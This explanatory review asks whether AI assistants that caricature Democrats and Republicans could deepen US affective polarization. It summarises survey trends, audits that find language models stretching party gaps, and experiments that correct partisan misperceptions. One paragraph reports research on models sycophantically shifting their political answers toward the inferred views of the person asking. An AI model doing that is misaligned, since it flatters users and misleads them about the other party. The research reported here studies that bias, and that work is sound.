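# Could AI Assistants That Exaggerate Partisans' Views Worsen Affective Polarization?

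## What affective polarization is and how an assistant could affect it

Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward supporters of their own party than toward supporters of the other party. It differs from policy polarization, which is the distance between the parties' positions on issues such as taxes or abortion. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes*, a guide to US survey data, gives the example of two people who agree on nearly every policy question but still think each other selfish or untrustworthy.

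People ask AI assistants about politics, including questions about what Republicans want on immigration or why Democrats vote as they do. Language models, the systems that write the answers, often describe a party's supporters as further from the other party than surveys show. Americans already make the same mistake. The worry is that assistants could deepen it by repeating it over millions of conversations, and that people with a more extreme picture of the other party will like its supporters less. Almost all the research comes from the United States, so "the parties" here are the Democrats and the Republicans.

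Political scientists call the party a person supports the in-party and the party a person opposes the out-party. Affective polarization combines warmth toward one's own side with partisan animosity, which is negative feeling toward out-party supporters. Someone who rates the in-party at 95 out of 100 and the out-party at 45 has the same gap as someone who rates them at 60 and 10, though only the second person feels real hostility. *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* (Bankert and Zingher, 2026) therefore uses out-party ratings alone. In its survey of 1,003 Americans, strength of attachment to one party was a poor predictor of hostility to the other, explaining no more than about 2 percent of the variation.

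### The feeling thermometer and the American trend

The longest record comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey. It uses a feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu et al., 2024) puts the rise in animosity between 1978 and 2016 at 21.9 points, or about 0.6 points a year. Anything that added one point to the national average would equal a little under two years of that trend.

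The 21.9 probably reflects a change in survey method as well as a change in feeling, though. According to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), the average rating of the other party among people who spoke to an interviewer fell only 17 points, from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016. The difference probably arises because the ANES relied on interviewers for most of its history and later let people fill in the survey themselves. People rate the other party 6 to 8 points lower when no interviewer is listening. So part of the measured rise in polarization is probably greater frankness, but the fall among interviewed respondents shows that most of it is real.

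By 2024 average warmth toward the other party had fallen to 26 in interviews. The University of Arizona, whose series seems to pool both kinds of respondent, puts it at 20.6. In the same series, warmth toward people's own party hardly changed (70.7 in 1978, 70.1 in 2024). The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculate the gap between the two ratings somewhat differently and get 27.4 points in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020. The levels vary with the method, but the gap roughly doubled on either calculation.

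More recent figures exist, but none continues the ANES series. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that, before talking to a chatbot, Democratic participants had an average gap of 53.4 points and Republican participants had one of 45.1. The Center for Communication and Civic Renewal's *How Americans’ Views Have Changed Under Trump* (2026) covers trust instead of warmth. In spring 2026, 7 percent of Republicans trusted the Democrats in their state, and 5 percent of Democrats trusted the Republicans in theirs. Members of both parties had grown more distrustful of each other since fall 2024.

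Measured affective polarization changes little from month to month. In *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of antidemocratic attitudes in the American public, monthly averages moved by only a point or two. The Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report* found no difference in affective polarization before and after that year's presidential election.

Affective polarization has not risen in every country. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared twelve wealthy democracies over four decades and found the largest increase in the United States, smaller increases in five countries and decreases in six. *Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective* reports upward trends in eleven of seventeen countries and downward trends in the other six. Findings about American voters may not apply to countries with several parties and frequent coalition governments.

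The thermometer also doesn't always measure feelings toward ordinary voters. Until 1982 the ANES asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans"; it then switched to "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party". When people hear the name of a party, many think of its leaders and activists, whom they tend to like less than its voters. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes horizontal polarization (between citizens) from vertical polarization (toward parties and elites). Any effect of an assistant that exaggerates what ordinary voters think would mainly be on horizontal polarization, but the best long-run series measures a mixture of the two.

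A low rating also doesn't amount to hatred, according to Good Authority. Bankert and Zingher found that in August 2024 respondents rated out-party supporters at about 24 out of 100 and described their character harshly. But the respondents' average score was only 0.36 on a social distance scale that runs from 0 (no wish to avoid the other side) to 1 (the strongest wish). Many people who think badly of the other party would apparently still work with its supporters or live next door to them.

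Some of partisans' dislike for the other side may be reasonable. The parties' programmes have grown more different, so a voter who cares about the outcome has grounds to view the other side less favourably. The concern about assistants is with the part of the dislike that rests on false beliefs.

### What people get wrong about the other party

In this literature, a misperception is a belief about a party's supporters that differs from what surveys of those supporters show. The most striking misperceptions are about who the supporters are. For *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) asked 1,000 Americans in March 2015 to guess what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to groups that people associate with the party.

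| Group | Average guess (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7 | 6.3 |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 39.3 | 10.5 |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 28.7 | 8.7 |
| Democrats who are Black | 41.9 | 23.9 |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38.2 | 2.2 |
| Republicans aged 65 or older | 39.1 | 21.3 |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 41.6 | 34.3 |
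| Republicans who live in the South | 40.4 | 35.7 |

On average, the guesses exceeded the truth by 342 percent, in large part because of the question about income, where the average guess was seventeen times too high. Across the other seven groups, the average excess was about 157 percent. The guesses about evangelicals and Southerners were not far off. People overestimated for both parties, but their errors were larger for the out-party than for their own. For seven of the eight groups, those who followed political news most closely made the largest errors.

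Ahler and Sood explain the pattern with a theory of stereotypes. A trait becomes part of a group's image when it is much more common inside the group than outside it, that is, when the ratio

P(trait | group) / P(trait | everyone else)

is high. The ratio can be high for a trait that hardly anyone has. If 6 percent of one party's supporters and 2 percent of everyone else share some trait, the ratio is 3, and 94 percent of the party's supporters still lack it. People who reason from the image forget the 94 percent. They also have few chances to correct it, because a party is too large for anyone to meet, and partisans know relatively few people on the other side. What they know of it comes mostly from intermediaries. Ahler and Sood had the mass media in mind, but an assistant that answers questions about Democrats or Republicans has the same position.

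A person could know exactly who votes Republican and still misjudge what Republicans want. Bordalo and colleagues show in *Issue Salience and Political Stereotypes* that American voters exaggerate the differences between the parties on a range of issues, most of all on the issues they consider important. The size of the error also shifts with events. After the Cold War ended in 1991 and attention turned to domestic issues, perceived differences on those issues grew relative to the real ones; after the attacks of September 2001, the reverse happened. Beliefs about the other party can therefore change a good deal while its supporters barely change, which is a precondition for assistants to have any effect. People who see a wider gap also tend to be more affectively polarized, although that correlation doesn't show which causes which.

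Partisans also see a large gap in support for democratic values where there is almost none. In *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) asked Democrats and Republicans how much they valued democratic principles such as fraud-free elections. Both groups averaged about 90 on a 100-point scale, less than two points apart. But Democrats thought their own side valued these principles 32 to 39 points more than Republicans did, and Republicans put their own side 40 or 41 points ahead.

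Partisans can also be wrong in their meta-perceptions, which are beliefs about what the other side thinks of their own. Pasek and colleagues describe earlier work as showing that partisans severely overestimate how much the other side dislikes them. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) followed the same people through the 2020 election and found milder overestimation. Before the vote, 59 percent overestimated the other party's dislike, but the median error was only about 4 points and the average error was not distinguishable from zero. Afterward, 67 percent overestimated it, with a median error of about 7 points. Most of the increase came from respondents not noticing that the other party's actual dislike had fallen slightly. This looks like the mildest of the four kinds of misperception, at least on the thermometer, and partisans who believe the other side dislikes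 them are largely right.

### Caricature, and how it differs from slant

A caricature is a description of a party's supporters that, compared with survey data, overstates their distance from the other party or understates their variety. Suppose that 65 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats support a new border measure, and a user asks an assistant what the two parties' voters think of it. The figures and both answers below are invented.

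One possible answer is, "Republicans back the measure because they see immigration as a threat. Democrats reject it as cruel." Another is, "About two in three Republicans and one in three Democrats support it. Both parties' voters are divided." The first answer is a caricature because it leaves out the third of each party that disagrees with the rest. It also gives each side a single motive without evidence from the survey.

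The party gap ratio measures the first part of this. It is the difference between the parties as a model portrays it, divided by the difference a survey finds, so an accurate answer scores 1. If a reader takes the first answer to mean 100 percent of Republicans and no Democrats, the ratio is 100/30, or about 3.3. The ratio becomes erratic when the real difference is close to zero, as it is for democratic values. It also doesn't measure variety within each party, so a model could get both parties' averages right and still describe every Republican as holding the average Republican view.

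Exaggerating partisans' views is different from political slant, which is a tendency to favour one party's positions. Suppose a model puts support for the border measure at 90 percent among Republicans and 10 percent among Democrats, when the true figures are 65 and 35. A test for favouritism could easily miss this error because the model has moved each party 25 points outward, leaving the midpoint between them at 50. Its party gap ratio, however, is 80/30, or about 2.7. Another model might argue for Democratic positions whenever someone asks its opinion and still report accurately what Republicans believe. Making assistants politically even-handed therefore does not automatically make them accurate about voters.

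### The four links

Assistants could raise affective polarization this way only if they exaggerate partisans' views, users come to believe the exaggeration, the belief makes users dislike the other party more, and the effect lasts and reaches enough people to matter nationally. Because these steps multiply, the overall effect would be small if any one of them were close to zero, even if the others were strong.

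Researchers audit models for exaggeration by comparing their answers with what real partisans told pollsters. Many audits use a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a member of some group, such as a Republican voter. Others ask for a direct description of what the group's members think. Direct descriptions are closer to what a curious user would see, so exaggeration in a persona is weaker evidence about everyday conversations.

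Testing whether users believe an assistant's description of the other party requires an experiment in which researchers randomly assign who sees the description, then measure what each person believes about that party. An assistant does damage only if its description is more exaggerated than what the user already believes or would have picked up elsewhere. For example, if someone thinks 32 percent of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual and an assistant tells them 15 percent, that figure is an exaggeration, but it still moves them closer to the truth.

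People who already dislike a party may be readier to believe bad things about it, so a correlation between belief and dislike doesn't show that the belief causes the dislike. Researchers therefore change the belief and measure whether the feeling changes too. They usually do this with a correction, which tells people what the other party's supporters really think or are like, as Ahler and Sood did in their experiments. A megastudy tests many such treatments at once against the same control group and outcomes, so their effects can be compared. But corrections make beliefs about the other party more favorable, and applying their results to assistants means assuming that exaggeration would have an opposite effect of similar size. Experiments with media that make the other party look worse are closer to what an exaggerating assistant would do. Chatbot experiments such as *Synthetic Contact with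 AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* use the right medium and can measure belief and feeling in the same people.

To measure duration, researchers survey participants again days or weeks later and calculate retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains. If a treatment shifts animosity by 4 points at first and the shift is 1 point a month later, retention is 25 percent. Reach depends on how many people ask assistants about the other party, how often they ask, and what answers they get. Measuring it requires records of real conversations and repeated surveys of the same people as their use of assistants changes.

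## Audits: do language models exaggerate what partisans believe?

Researchers can measure a model's exaggeration with a formula that economists wrote for human beliefs. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues built it on the theory of stereotypes that Ahler and Sood also use. In *Issue Salience and Political Stereotypes* they find that American voters' errors about the parties follow the real differences, and in particular how much more common extreme attitudes are in one party than in the other. The formula is

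believed mean of A = (1 + g) × true mean of A − g × true mean of B

where A and B are the two parties' supporters and g is the strength of the exaggeration. Put another way, the believed mean of A is the true mean plus g times the real difference between A and B. A g of 0 means the belief is accurate, and a negative g means it understates the difference.

Suppose a survey asks people to place themselves on health insurance, from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance), and Republicans average 4.8 and Democrats 3.0. Someone with a g of 0.4 believes the Republican mean is 1.4 × 4.8 − 0.4 × 3.0 = 5.52 and the Democratic mean is 1.4 × 3.0 − 0.4 × 4.8 = 2.28. They believe the parties differ by 3.24 points, when the real difference is 1.8. Each party's believed mean is further out than its real mean by g times the real difference. If g is the same for both parties, the believed difference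 is therefore 1 + 2g times the real one, and this multiplier equals the party gap ratio. Here the multiplier is 1.8, which is the same number as the real difference in points only by coincidence.

The formula can only exaggerate real differences, so it can't explain partisans' mistaken belief that the other side cares much less about democracy. A language model could repeat that mistake, and g would be a poor way to detect it.

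### Older models placed the parties further apart than people did

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to six models from the GPT-4 era. They had each model place Democrats and Republicans on the answer scales for ten ANES policy questions, 20 times per question. They compared the results with where the parties' supporters had placed themselves and where human respondents had placed the parties. On health insurance, the real figures were close to those in the example above.

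| Who made the placement | Republicans | Democrats | Difference | Party gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, placing themselves | 4.90 | 3.10 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| People, placing the parties | 5.13 | 2.88 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.90 | 2.30 | 4.60 | 2.56 |

Across the ten questions, people had an average g of 0.44. Every model scored higher, from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. GPT-4 scored 0.89.

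These averages give too much weight to questions on which the parties hardly differ. On women's rights, the real difference was only 0.27 points, so an error of less than one point in people's guesses produced a g of 3.26. Without that question, people's average g falls to about 0.13. Adding up the differences across questions is safer. On the nine questions with a seven-point scale, the real differences total 10.2 points, people's guesses 13.7 and GPT-3.5's placements 33.3. The party gap ratios are therefore about 1.35 for people and 3.3 for GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 still exaggerated more than people did by this method.

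In the comparison with voters, part of the measured exaggeration may be a real difference between parties and their supporters. No recalculation can fix this, because voters placed themselves, while people and models placed the party. The survey asked people about "the Democratic Party", and the prompts for the models used "Democrats" and "Republicans". Anyone who took the question to be about leaders or platforms could correctly have put the parties further apart than their voters. This affects the comparison between models and people less, because both answered nearly the same question.

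In both comparisons, the surveys and the model may describe different periods. The survey data include as many as 22,629 Democrats on a single question, a number that takes many election years to reach, while a model presumably describes the parties as they are now. Since the parties have moved apart, some of the apparent exaggeration could be an accurate description of the later period.

Jeoung and colleagues also used a questionnaire about moral principles, which 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats had answered. The models exaggerated less on this questionnaire. The average g ranged from 0.02 to 0.90 for five of the models and was −0.33 for Llama 3 8B, which understated the difference. The models mostly overstated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority, and were more accurate on harm and purity. There were no human guesses for comparison.

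Results on two of the policy questions suggest that the models' errors have the same source as people's. In Bordalo's account, people's image of a group shifts toward whatever distinguishes it from other groups. On defense spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, the midpoint, but the answer that best distinguished Republicans from Democrats was 6, and GPT-3.5 overshot the Republican average by 2.01 points. On the general scale from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most common and the most distinctive Republican answer, and GPT-3.5 overshot by 0.89 points. This pattern fits Bordalo's account, but two questions are too few to test it.

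Prompting helped somewhat. Jeoung and colleagues tried warning the models about stereotyping, asking them to revise their answers in light of the warning, and asking them for reasons. They measured the results with an index that rises when a model makes an answer highly distinctive of a party even though few of the party's supporters give it. GPT-4's score on the policy questions fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 in the survey data. But the index is a poor measure of the party gap. Without any of these prompts, Qwen 2.5 scored 11, below the survey's value, but its g was still 0.76.

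### Recent models playing partisans

All of those models are several generations old. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested newer ones using persona prompts. For each real survey respondent, the researchers wrote a short profile giving age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and had a model answer the survey as that person. They then compared the simulated public with the real one.

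The audits used three American surveys: a study of newspaper op-eds with 622 paid online participants and 14 questions, the 2024 General Social Survey with 856 respondents from a national probability sample and 12 questions, and a study of federal spending with 1,284 respondents and five questions. They tested three models. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B are open models that anyone can download. GPT-6.1-Sol is a closed OpenAI model and was tested only on the op-ed study, in October 2026. In the table, 1 means the simulated public matches the real one.

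| Model and survey | Party gap ratio | Spread within each party | Share of variance that party explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, op-ed study | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, spending study | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, op-ed study | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma, spending study | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
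| GPT-6.1-Sol, op-ed study | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |
| Two samples of real people | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 |

Every model put the parties too far apart on every survey. The error was much larger than the difference between two samples of real people. Every model also made the members of each party too alike. GPT-6.1-Sol did worst on both measures. It put the parties 2.23 times as far apart as they really are, and its Republicans differed from one another only 41 percent as much as real Republicans do. On average, the same was true of its Democrats.

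The two errors reinforce each other in the last column. Suppose party explains 10 percent of the variance in people's answers. Stretching the gap between the parties by 2.23 multiplies the variance between them by about 5, because variance scales with the square of distance. Shrinking the spread within each party to 0.41 of its original size cuts the variance there to about a sixth. Party would then explain roughly 77 percent of the variance, 7.7 times the original share and close to the 7.56 that Bang and colleagues measured. Party is therefore a very strong predictor of a GPT-6.1-Sol persona's opinion on a given issue, though it is only a weak predictor of a real person's.

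The personas were also too consistent across issues. Their answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol again had the highest ratio.

Several features of the set-up may have raised GPT-6.1-Sol's figures. Bang and colleagues ran it at low reasoning effort, through OpenAI's coding tool instead of its chat product. It gave all 14 answers in a single reply, so each answer could influence the next and pull the persona toward a consistent party line, whereas the open models handled each question separately. The op-ed participants were a convenience sample, and the study dates from 2018, so some of the gap may reflect how the parties have changed since. The two open models exaggerated less on the 2024 survey than on the op-ed study, though the survey asked different questions. Nobody knows how GPT-6.1-Sol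 would have done on that survey. The results do rule out the idea that exaggeration fades by itself as models improve, since the most capable of the three models had the largest errors.

Bang and colleagues tried to make personas less uniform by raising the model's randomness setting, adding invented life stories, and reminding the model that real people often hold mixed views. These changes mostly made each simulated person less consistent. Real participants who answered the same questions ten days apart switched to the other side of the scale's midpoint 8.1 percent of the time, while Qwen's personas switched 14.9 to 18.1 percent of the time after these changes. Added randomness doesn't reproduce the pattern among real Republicans, who disagree with one another but mostly keep their own opinions from one week to the next.

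For GPT-6.1-Sol, the reminder about mixed views lowered the party gap ratio from 2.23 to 1.65, but it also lowered the spread within each party from 0.41 to 0.33, making members of the same party even more alike. Measuring only the gap would have shown an improvement and missed the narrower spread.

A better remedy was to give each persona its own fixed level of interest in politics, personal values, and issues on which it disagrees with its party. After an adjustment to match the public's overall answers, this lowered the party gap ratio on the op-ed study from 1.60 to 1.12 for Qwen and from 1.94 to 1.15 for Gemma. GPT-6.1-Sol improved only partially. The method is meant for people who simulate surveys and requires them to name every issue in advance, so it offers little to someone who asks an assistant what Republicans think.

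Persona prompts can distort more than partisans' policy opinions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had models simulate Democrats and Republicans rating their interest in 235 books. Simulated Democrats answered "very likely" to read a book 25 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for real Democrats. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), three models generated social networks in which Democratic voters had more contact with Democrats than they report in surveys, and Republican voters had less contact with Democrats than they report. The party chatbots in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* expressed more extreme environmental views than the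 partisans they represented.

### Simulated partisans on social media

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined how simulated partisans write, which ratings on a scale don't measure. The study had six models write replies in place of 1,186 real users of X who had posted about the 2024 presidential election. Each model answered the same posts that the real user had answered. In one condition, the model received only the user's political leaning, as a score from −1 (left) to +1 (right). In the other, it received the user's name, profile text and 30 past posts, without the score.

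When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, most of the models wrote fairly mild replies that often showed no party loyalty. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users supported the Republican side about 45 percent of the time, and adding the users' past posts to the prompt raised that to 95 percent. The added posts also made the imitation more partisan for users whom Nudo and colleagues had classified as neutral, with the share of neutral replies falling from 71 to 13 percent.

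The style also became more extreme. About 13 percent of the real posts had an emoji and about 4 percent had a hashtag, but emojis and hashtags appeared in over 49 percent of the replies from Mistral's models. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as the real users, and some campaign hashtags, including #MAGA, 10 to 15 times as often. When given the past posts, Google's models also wrote rude or disrespectful replies more often than the real users, who did so about 5 percent of the time.

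Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerated both sides but caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. That asymmetry may not hold in general. It was slight in the hashtags, and most models that knew only a Republican user's leaning wrote replies that were less partisan than the user's own. In Jeoung and colleagues' results, GPT-4 exaggerated Democrats more on the policy questions, placing them about 1.4 points too far left and Republicans only about half a point too far right. Which party is exaggerated more seems to depend on the model and the task. The X study also relied on an automated classifier to decide which posts were partisan, and classifiers have their own biases.

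These personas imitated opinions and style, but Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, studied dislike and how it changes. At America in One Room, a 2019 event, 526 registered voters read balanced briefings on five policy areas and discussed them. Afterward, the participants' hostile judgments of the other party, such as that its supporters don't think clearly, had fallen by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab built a persona for each participant and gave it the same briefings. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile, with increases among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile, but their hostility fell by five to seven times as much as the real participants' did. DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed.

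The real voters also met and talked, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The models' answers were also unstable. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the effect of deliberation on real voters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the size of any change, but it does show that a persona with plausible opinions can still badly misrepresent how partisans feel about each other.

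### Why personas turn into caricatures

One explanation for the exaggeration is that a model gives the most likely answer for each persona, even if its estimate of the party's overall support is accurate. In the invented example where 65 percent of Republicans support a border measure, support is the most likely answer for a Republican persona described by little more than party. A model that answers this way for a hundred such personas will produce a hundred votes in favor instead of about 65.

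Meister and colleagues found something similar when they gave models the exact chance of heads and had them simulate a coin flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "heads" didn't match the chance they had been given. The mismatch largely disappeared when the models instead wrote the chance as a number or produced a run of 30 flips. Meister and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and simulation.

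The pressure to stay in character may add to the problem. Wali and Tayyab suggest that a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona, much as a sycophantic model conforms to its user's opinions. That fits their finding that GPT-5.1 changed direction on questions about the other party but overshot in the human direction on questions about the persona's own party. Their account only describes behavior, though, because they didn't look inside the models for a mechanism.

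Other explanations concern the training text. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and Nudo and colleagues argue, without testing it, that models give extra weight to slogans and party labels because these predict the surrounding words so well. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that a persona answers as outsiders imagine the group rather than as its members would. Much of the writing about Republicans is by people who aren't Republicans, so a model could easily learn the outside view.

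Further training then turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Kang and colleagues argue that this replaces the many voices in the original text with a single cautious, professional one. Jeoung and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B before and after chat training. The two versions gave the same placement in 40 percent of cases. The version without chat training exaggerated Republican positions less in 25 percent of cases and Democratic positions less in 5 percent. The comparison covered only one old model and ten questions, so it is weak evidence that chat training makes the exaggeration worse. It also suggests that much of the exaggeration precedes chat training.

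Kang and colleagues had more success with long life stories. They had models without chat training answer open-ended interview questions as an imaginary person, which produced consistent biographies that were on average about five times as long as those from an earlier method. Personas with these biographies came closer to real partisans' answers about the two parties, with up to 87 percent less error than other methods. This seems to contradict Nudo and colleagues, who found that more detail made personas more extreme. The kind of detail probably matters, since a life story covers family, work and upbringing, while the 30 posts in the X study all came from an election debate.

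### Asking about partisans directly

Apparently no one has published a test of how much today's leading assistants exaggerate when asked directly what Republicans or Democrats think. The available evidence comes from older models, and most of it is more reassuring than the persona results.

Meister and colleagues compared the two kinds of task using 100 contested survey questions on American life, along with the book ratings and a set of international questions. For each question, the models either produced a sequence of 30 simulated answers from a group or estimated the percentage of the group that would choose each option. The error was the share of people who would have to change their answer for the model's distribution to match the real one. All five models were more accurate when they stated percentages. The error fell from 0.325 to 0.226 for Anthropic's Claude Opus and from 0.278 to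 0.229 for GPT-4. Some of that advantage comes from sampling noise, since even 30 random draws from the real distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

Human participants also guessed the percentages on the American questions and the book ratings. Their error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.259 for the weaker GPT-3.5. This comparison matters more for polarization than the size of a model's error, because an assistant that exaggerates can still correct users who exaggerate more.

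However, this result doesn't settle whether models exaggerate partisans' views, because the score treats overstating and understating the difference between the parties as equally wrong. The score is also an average over six groups, including men, women, Black Americans and white Americans, with no separate result for the parties. In half of the tests, the prompt included real survey results for five similar questions, which an ordinary user wouldn't supply.

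Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) ran a larger test, using only GPT-4o-mini, in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and divided respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, the model answered 20 times as a member of the group and, separately, estimated what percentage of the group chose each answer. The direct estimate was closer to the group's true average than the 20 answers were in 73 percent of the 1,680 cases, and the average improvement was about 10 percent of the length of the scale.

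The two methods differed even more in the spread of answers. The personas' answers varied far too little, with a standard deviation 0.423 below the human one, while the direct descriptions varied slightly too much, at 0.042 above. So the model understated how much conservatives disagree with each other when it played them, but estimated this fairly well when it was asked for percentages. But GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, its training data may have included summaries of the survey, and the groups were defined by ideology, from very liberal to very conservative, rather than by party. Gong and colleagues also report how large the errors in the averages were, but not whether the model placed liberals and conservatives too far apart.

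Jeoung and colleagues' study also used direct description but found the opposite. The models placed the parties on a scale without role-playing, and they still exaggerated more than people did. The form of the question may explain the conflict. A model that has to give one number for "Republicans" can easily give the party line, whereas one that has to divide 100 percent among the possible answers must estimate how many Republicans disagree with that line. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking the same model both kinds of question.

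Everyday questions don't closely resemble either format. Someone who asks why Republicans oppose a climate bill usually gets a few paragraphs of prose, in which "Republicans believe" could mean 55 percent of Republicans or 95 percent. The question also assumes that they oppose the bill. A current assistant may look up a poll before answering, which could make its reply more accurate than any in these studies.

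A model's answer may also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models standard tests of political leaning and varied only what the prompt revealed about the asker. All six leaned left by default, but across 30,990 responses the measured leaning shifted with the asker's stated identity. The study measured the models' own politics, and it is unknown whether their descriptions of voters shift in the same way. If they do, a Democrat could get a harsher account of Republicans than a researcher who asks the same question in neutral terms, and auditors who ask each question only once would miss the difference.

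## Experiments that change beliefs about the other party

Even if assistants exaggerate and users believe them, dislike will rise only if beliefs about the other party's supporters affect feelings toward them. Nearly all the experiments that test this link do so by correcting people's inaccurate beliefs.

### Who the other party's supporters are

Most people who say that 38 percent of Republicans earn over $250,000 a year seem to believe it. If they were only expressing dislike, correcting the figure would change nothing. Ahler and Sood tested whether such guesses were sincere by offering some participants a bonus for each guess within five percentage points of the truth. A full set of good guesses would have nearly tripled their pay, but the guesses were no more accurate. The errors also persisted when participants had to make the shares add up to 100, and when they could see how common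 each group was among all Americans.

Ahler and Sood then corrected these beliefs in two experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The first had 1,036 participants and the second had 821. Some participants guessed what share of the other party belonged to each of four groups and then read the correct figures, while others only guessed. A control group rated the other party before seeing any of these questions.

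In the first experiment, participants rated the out-party on a feeling thermometer and placed its typical supporter on four policy scales. The ends of the scales were positions outside the political mainstream, such as a 100 percent tax on all income above a certain amount. The second experiment measured social distance with questions such as how unhappy people would be if a relative married an out-party supporter. In the table, thermometer scores are reversed so that higher numbers mean more dislike.

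| Outcome | Control group | Guessed only | Guessed, then read the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme placements of the typical out-party supporter (%) | 35 | 32 | 29 |
| Dislike of the out-party (0–100) | 73 | 68 | 67 |
| Social distance (0–100) | 66 | 65 | 64 |

Participants who read the facts learned them well. In the second experiment, their average error fell from 27.7 percentage points to 6.1. Compared with the control group, they disliked the out-party 6.4 points less in the first experiment and scored 2.5 points lower on social distance in the second.

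However, most of the drop in dislike also occurred among people who had only guessed. Reading the facts lowered dislike by a further 1.5 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Ahler and Sood suggest that writing down a number makes people notice how implausible their mental picture is, so guessing is itself a mild correction. They couldn't confirm this because they didn't ask the guessers for a second set of guesses. But participants' ratings of their own party stayed the same in all three groups, so a general change of mood is an unlikely explanation.

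An assistant's expected effect depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The facts improved people's beliefs by about 21.6 points. If that improvement lowered dislike by 6.4 points on the thermometer, dislike fell by about 0.3 points for each point of improvement in beliefs. If it lowered dislike by only 1.5 points, the ratio is about 0.07. Assuming the effect works in reverse, an assistant that made a user's beliefs 10 points worse would add about 3 points of dislike in the first case and 0.7 in the second. This is a rough calculation, since Ahler and Sood measured beliefs and thermometer ratings in separate experiments.

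Comparing people within each group gives better evidence that beliefs matter. In the control group, those with the most exaggerated beliefs disliked the out-party about 18 points more than those with the least exaggerated. Among people who had read the facts, the difference was about 1 point. We would expect this if the facts removed the part of the dislike that depended on false beliefs. But Ahler and Sood warn that their samples were too small to estimate these differences precisely.

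### What the other side thinks, and whether it supports violence

Correcting partisans' meta-perceptions, or their beliefs about what the other side thinks, can change other beliefs about that side. *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta perceptions* describes an experiment in which partisans learned that the other side viewed their party's actions less negatively than they had thought. These partisans then considered the other side less obstructionist. However, people can see their opponents as less obstructionist without liking them any better.

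The best-known of these experiments concern political violence. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies with 4,741 participants. Partisans overestimated the other party's support for violence, or its willingness to engage in it, by 245 to 442 percent. Showing some participants the true figure next to their own guess lowered their own support for violence by 34 percent in one experiment and their willingness to engage in it by 44 percent in another. The drop in willingness was still detectable a month later. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023), by another group that included Mernyk and Pink, reports similar results for elected politicians.

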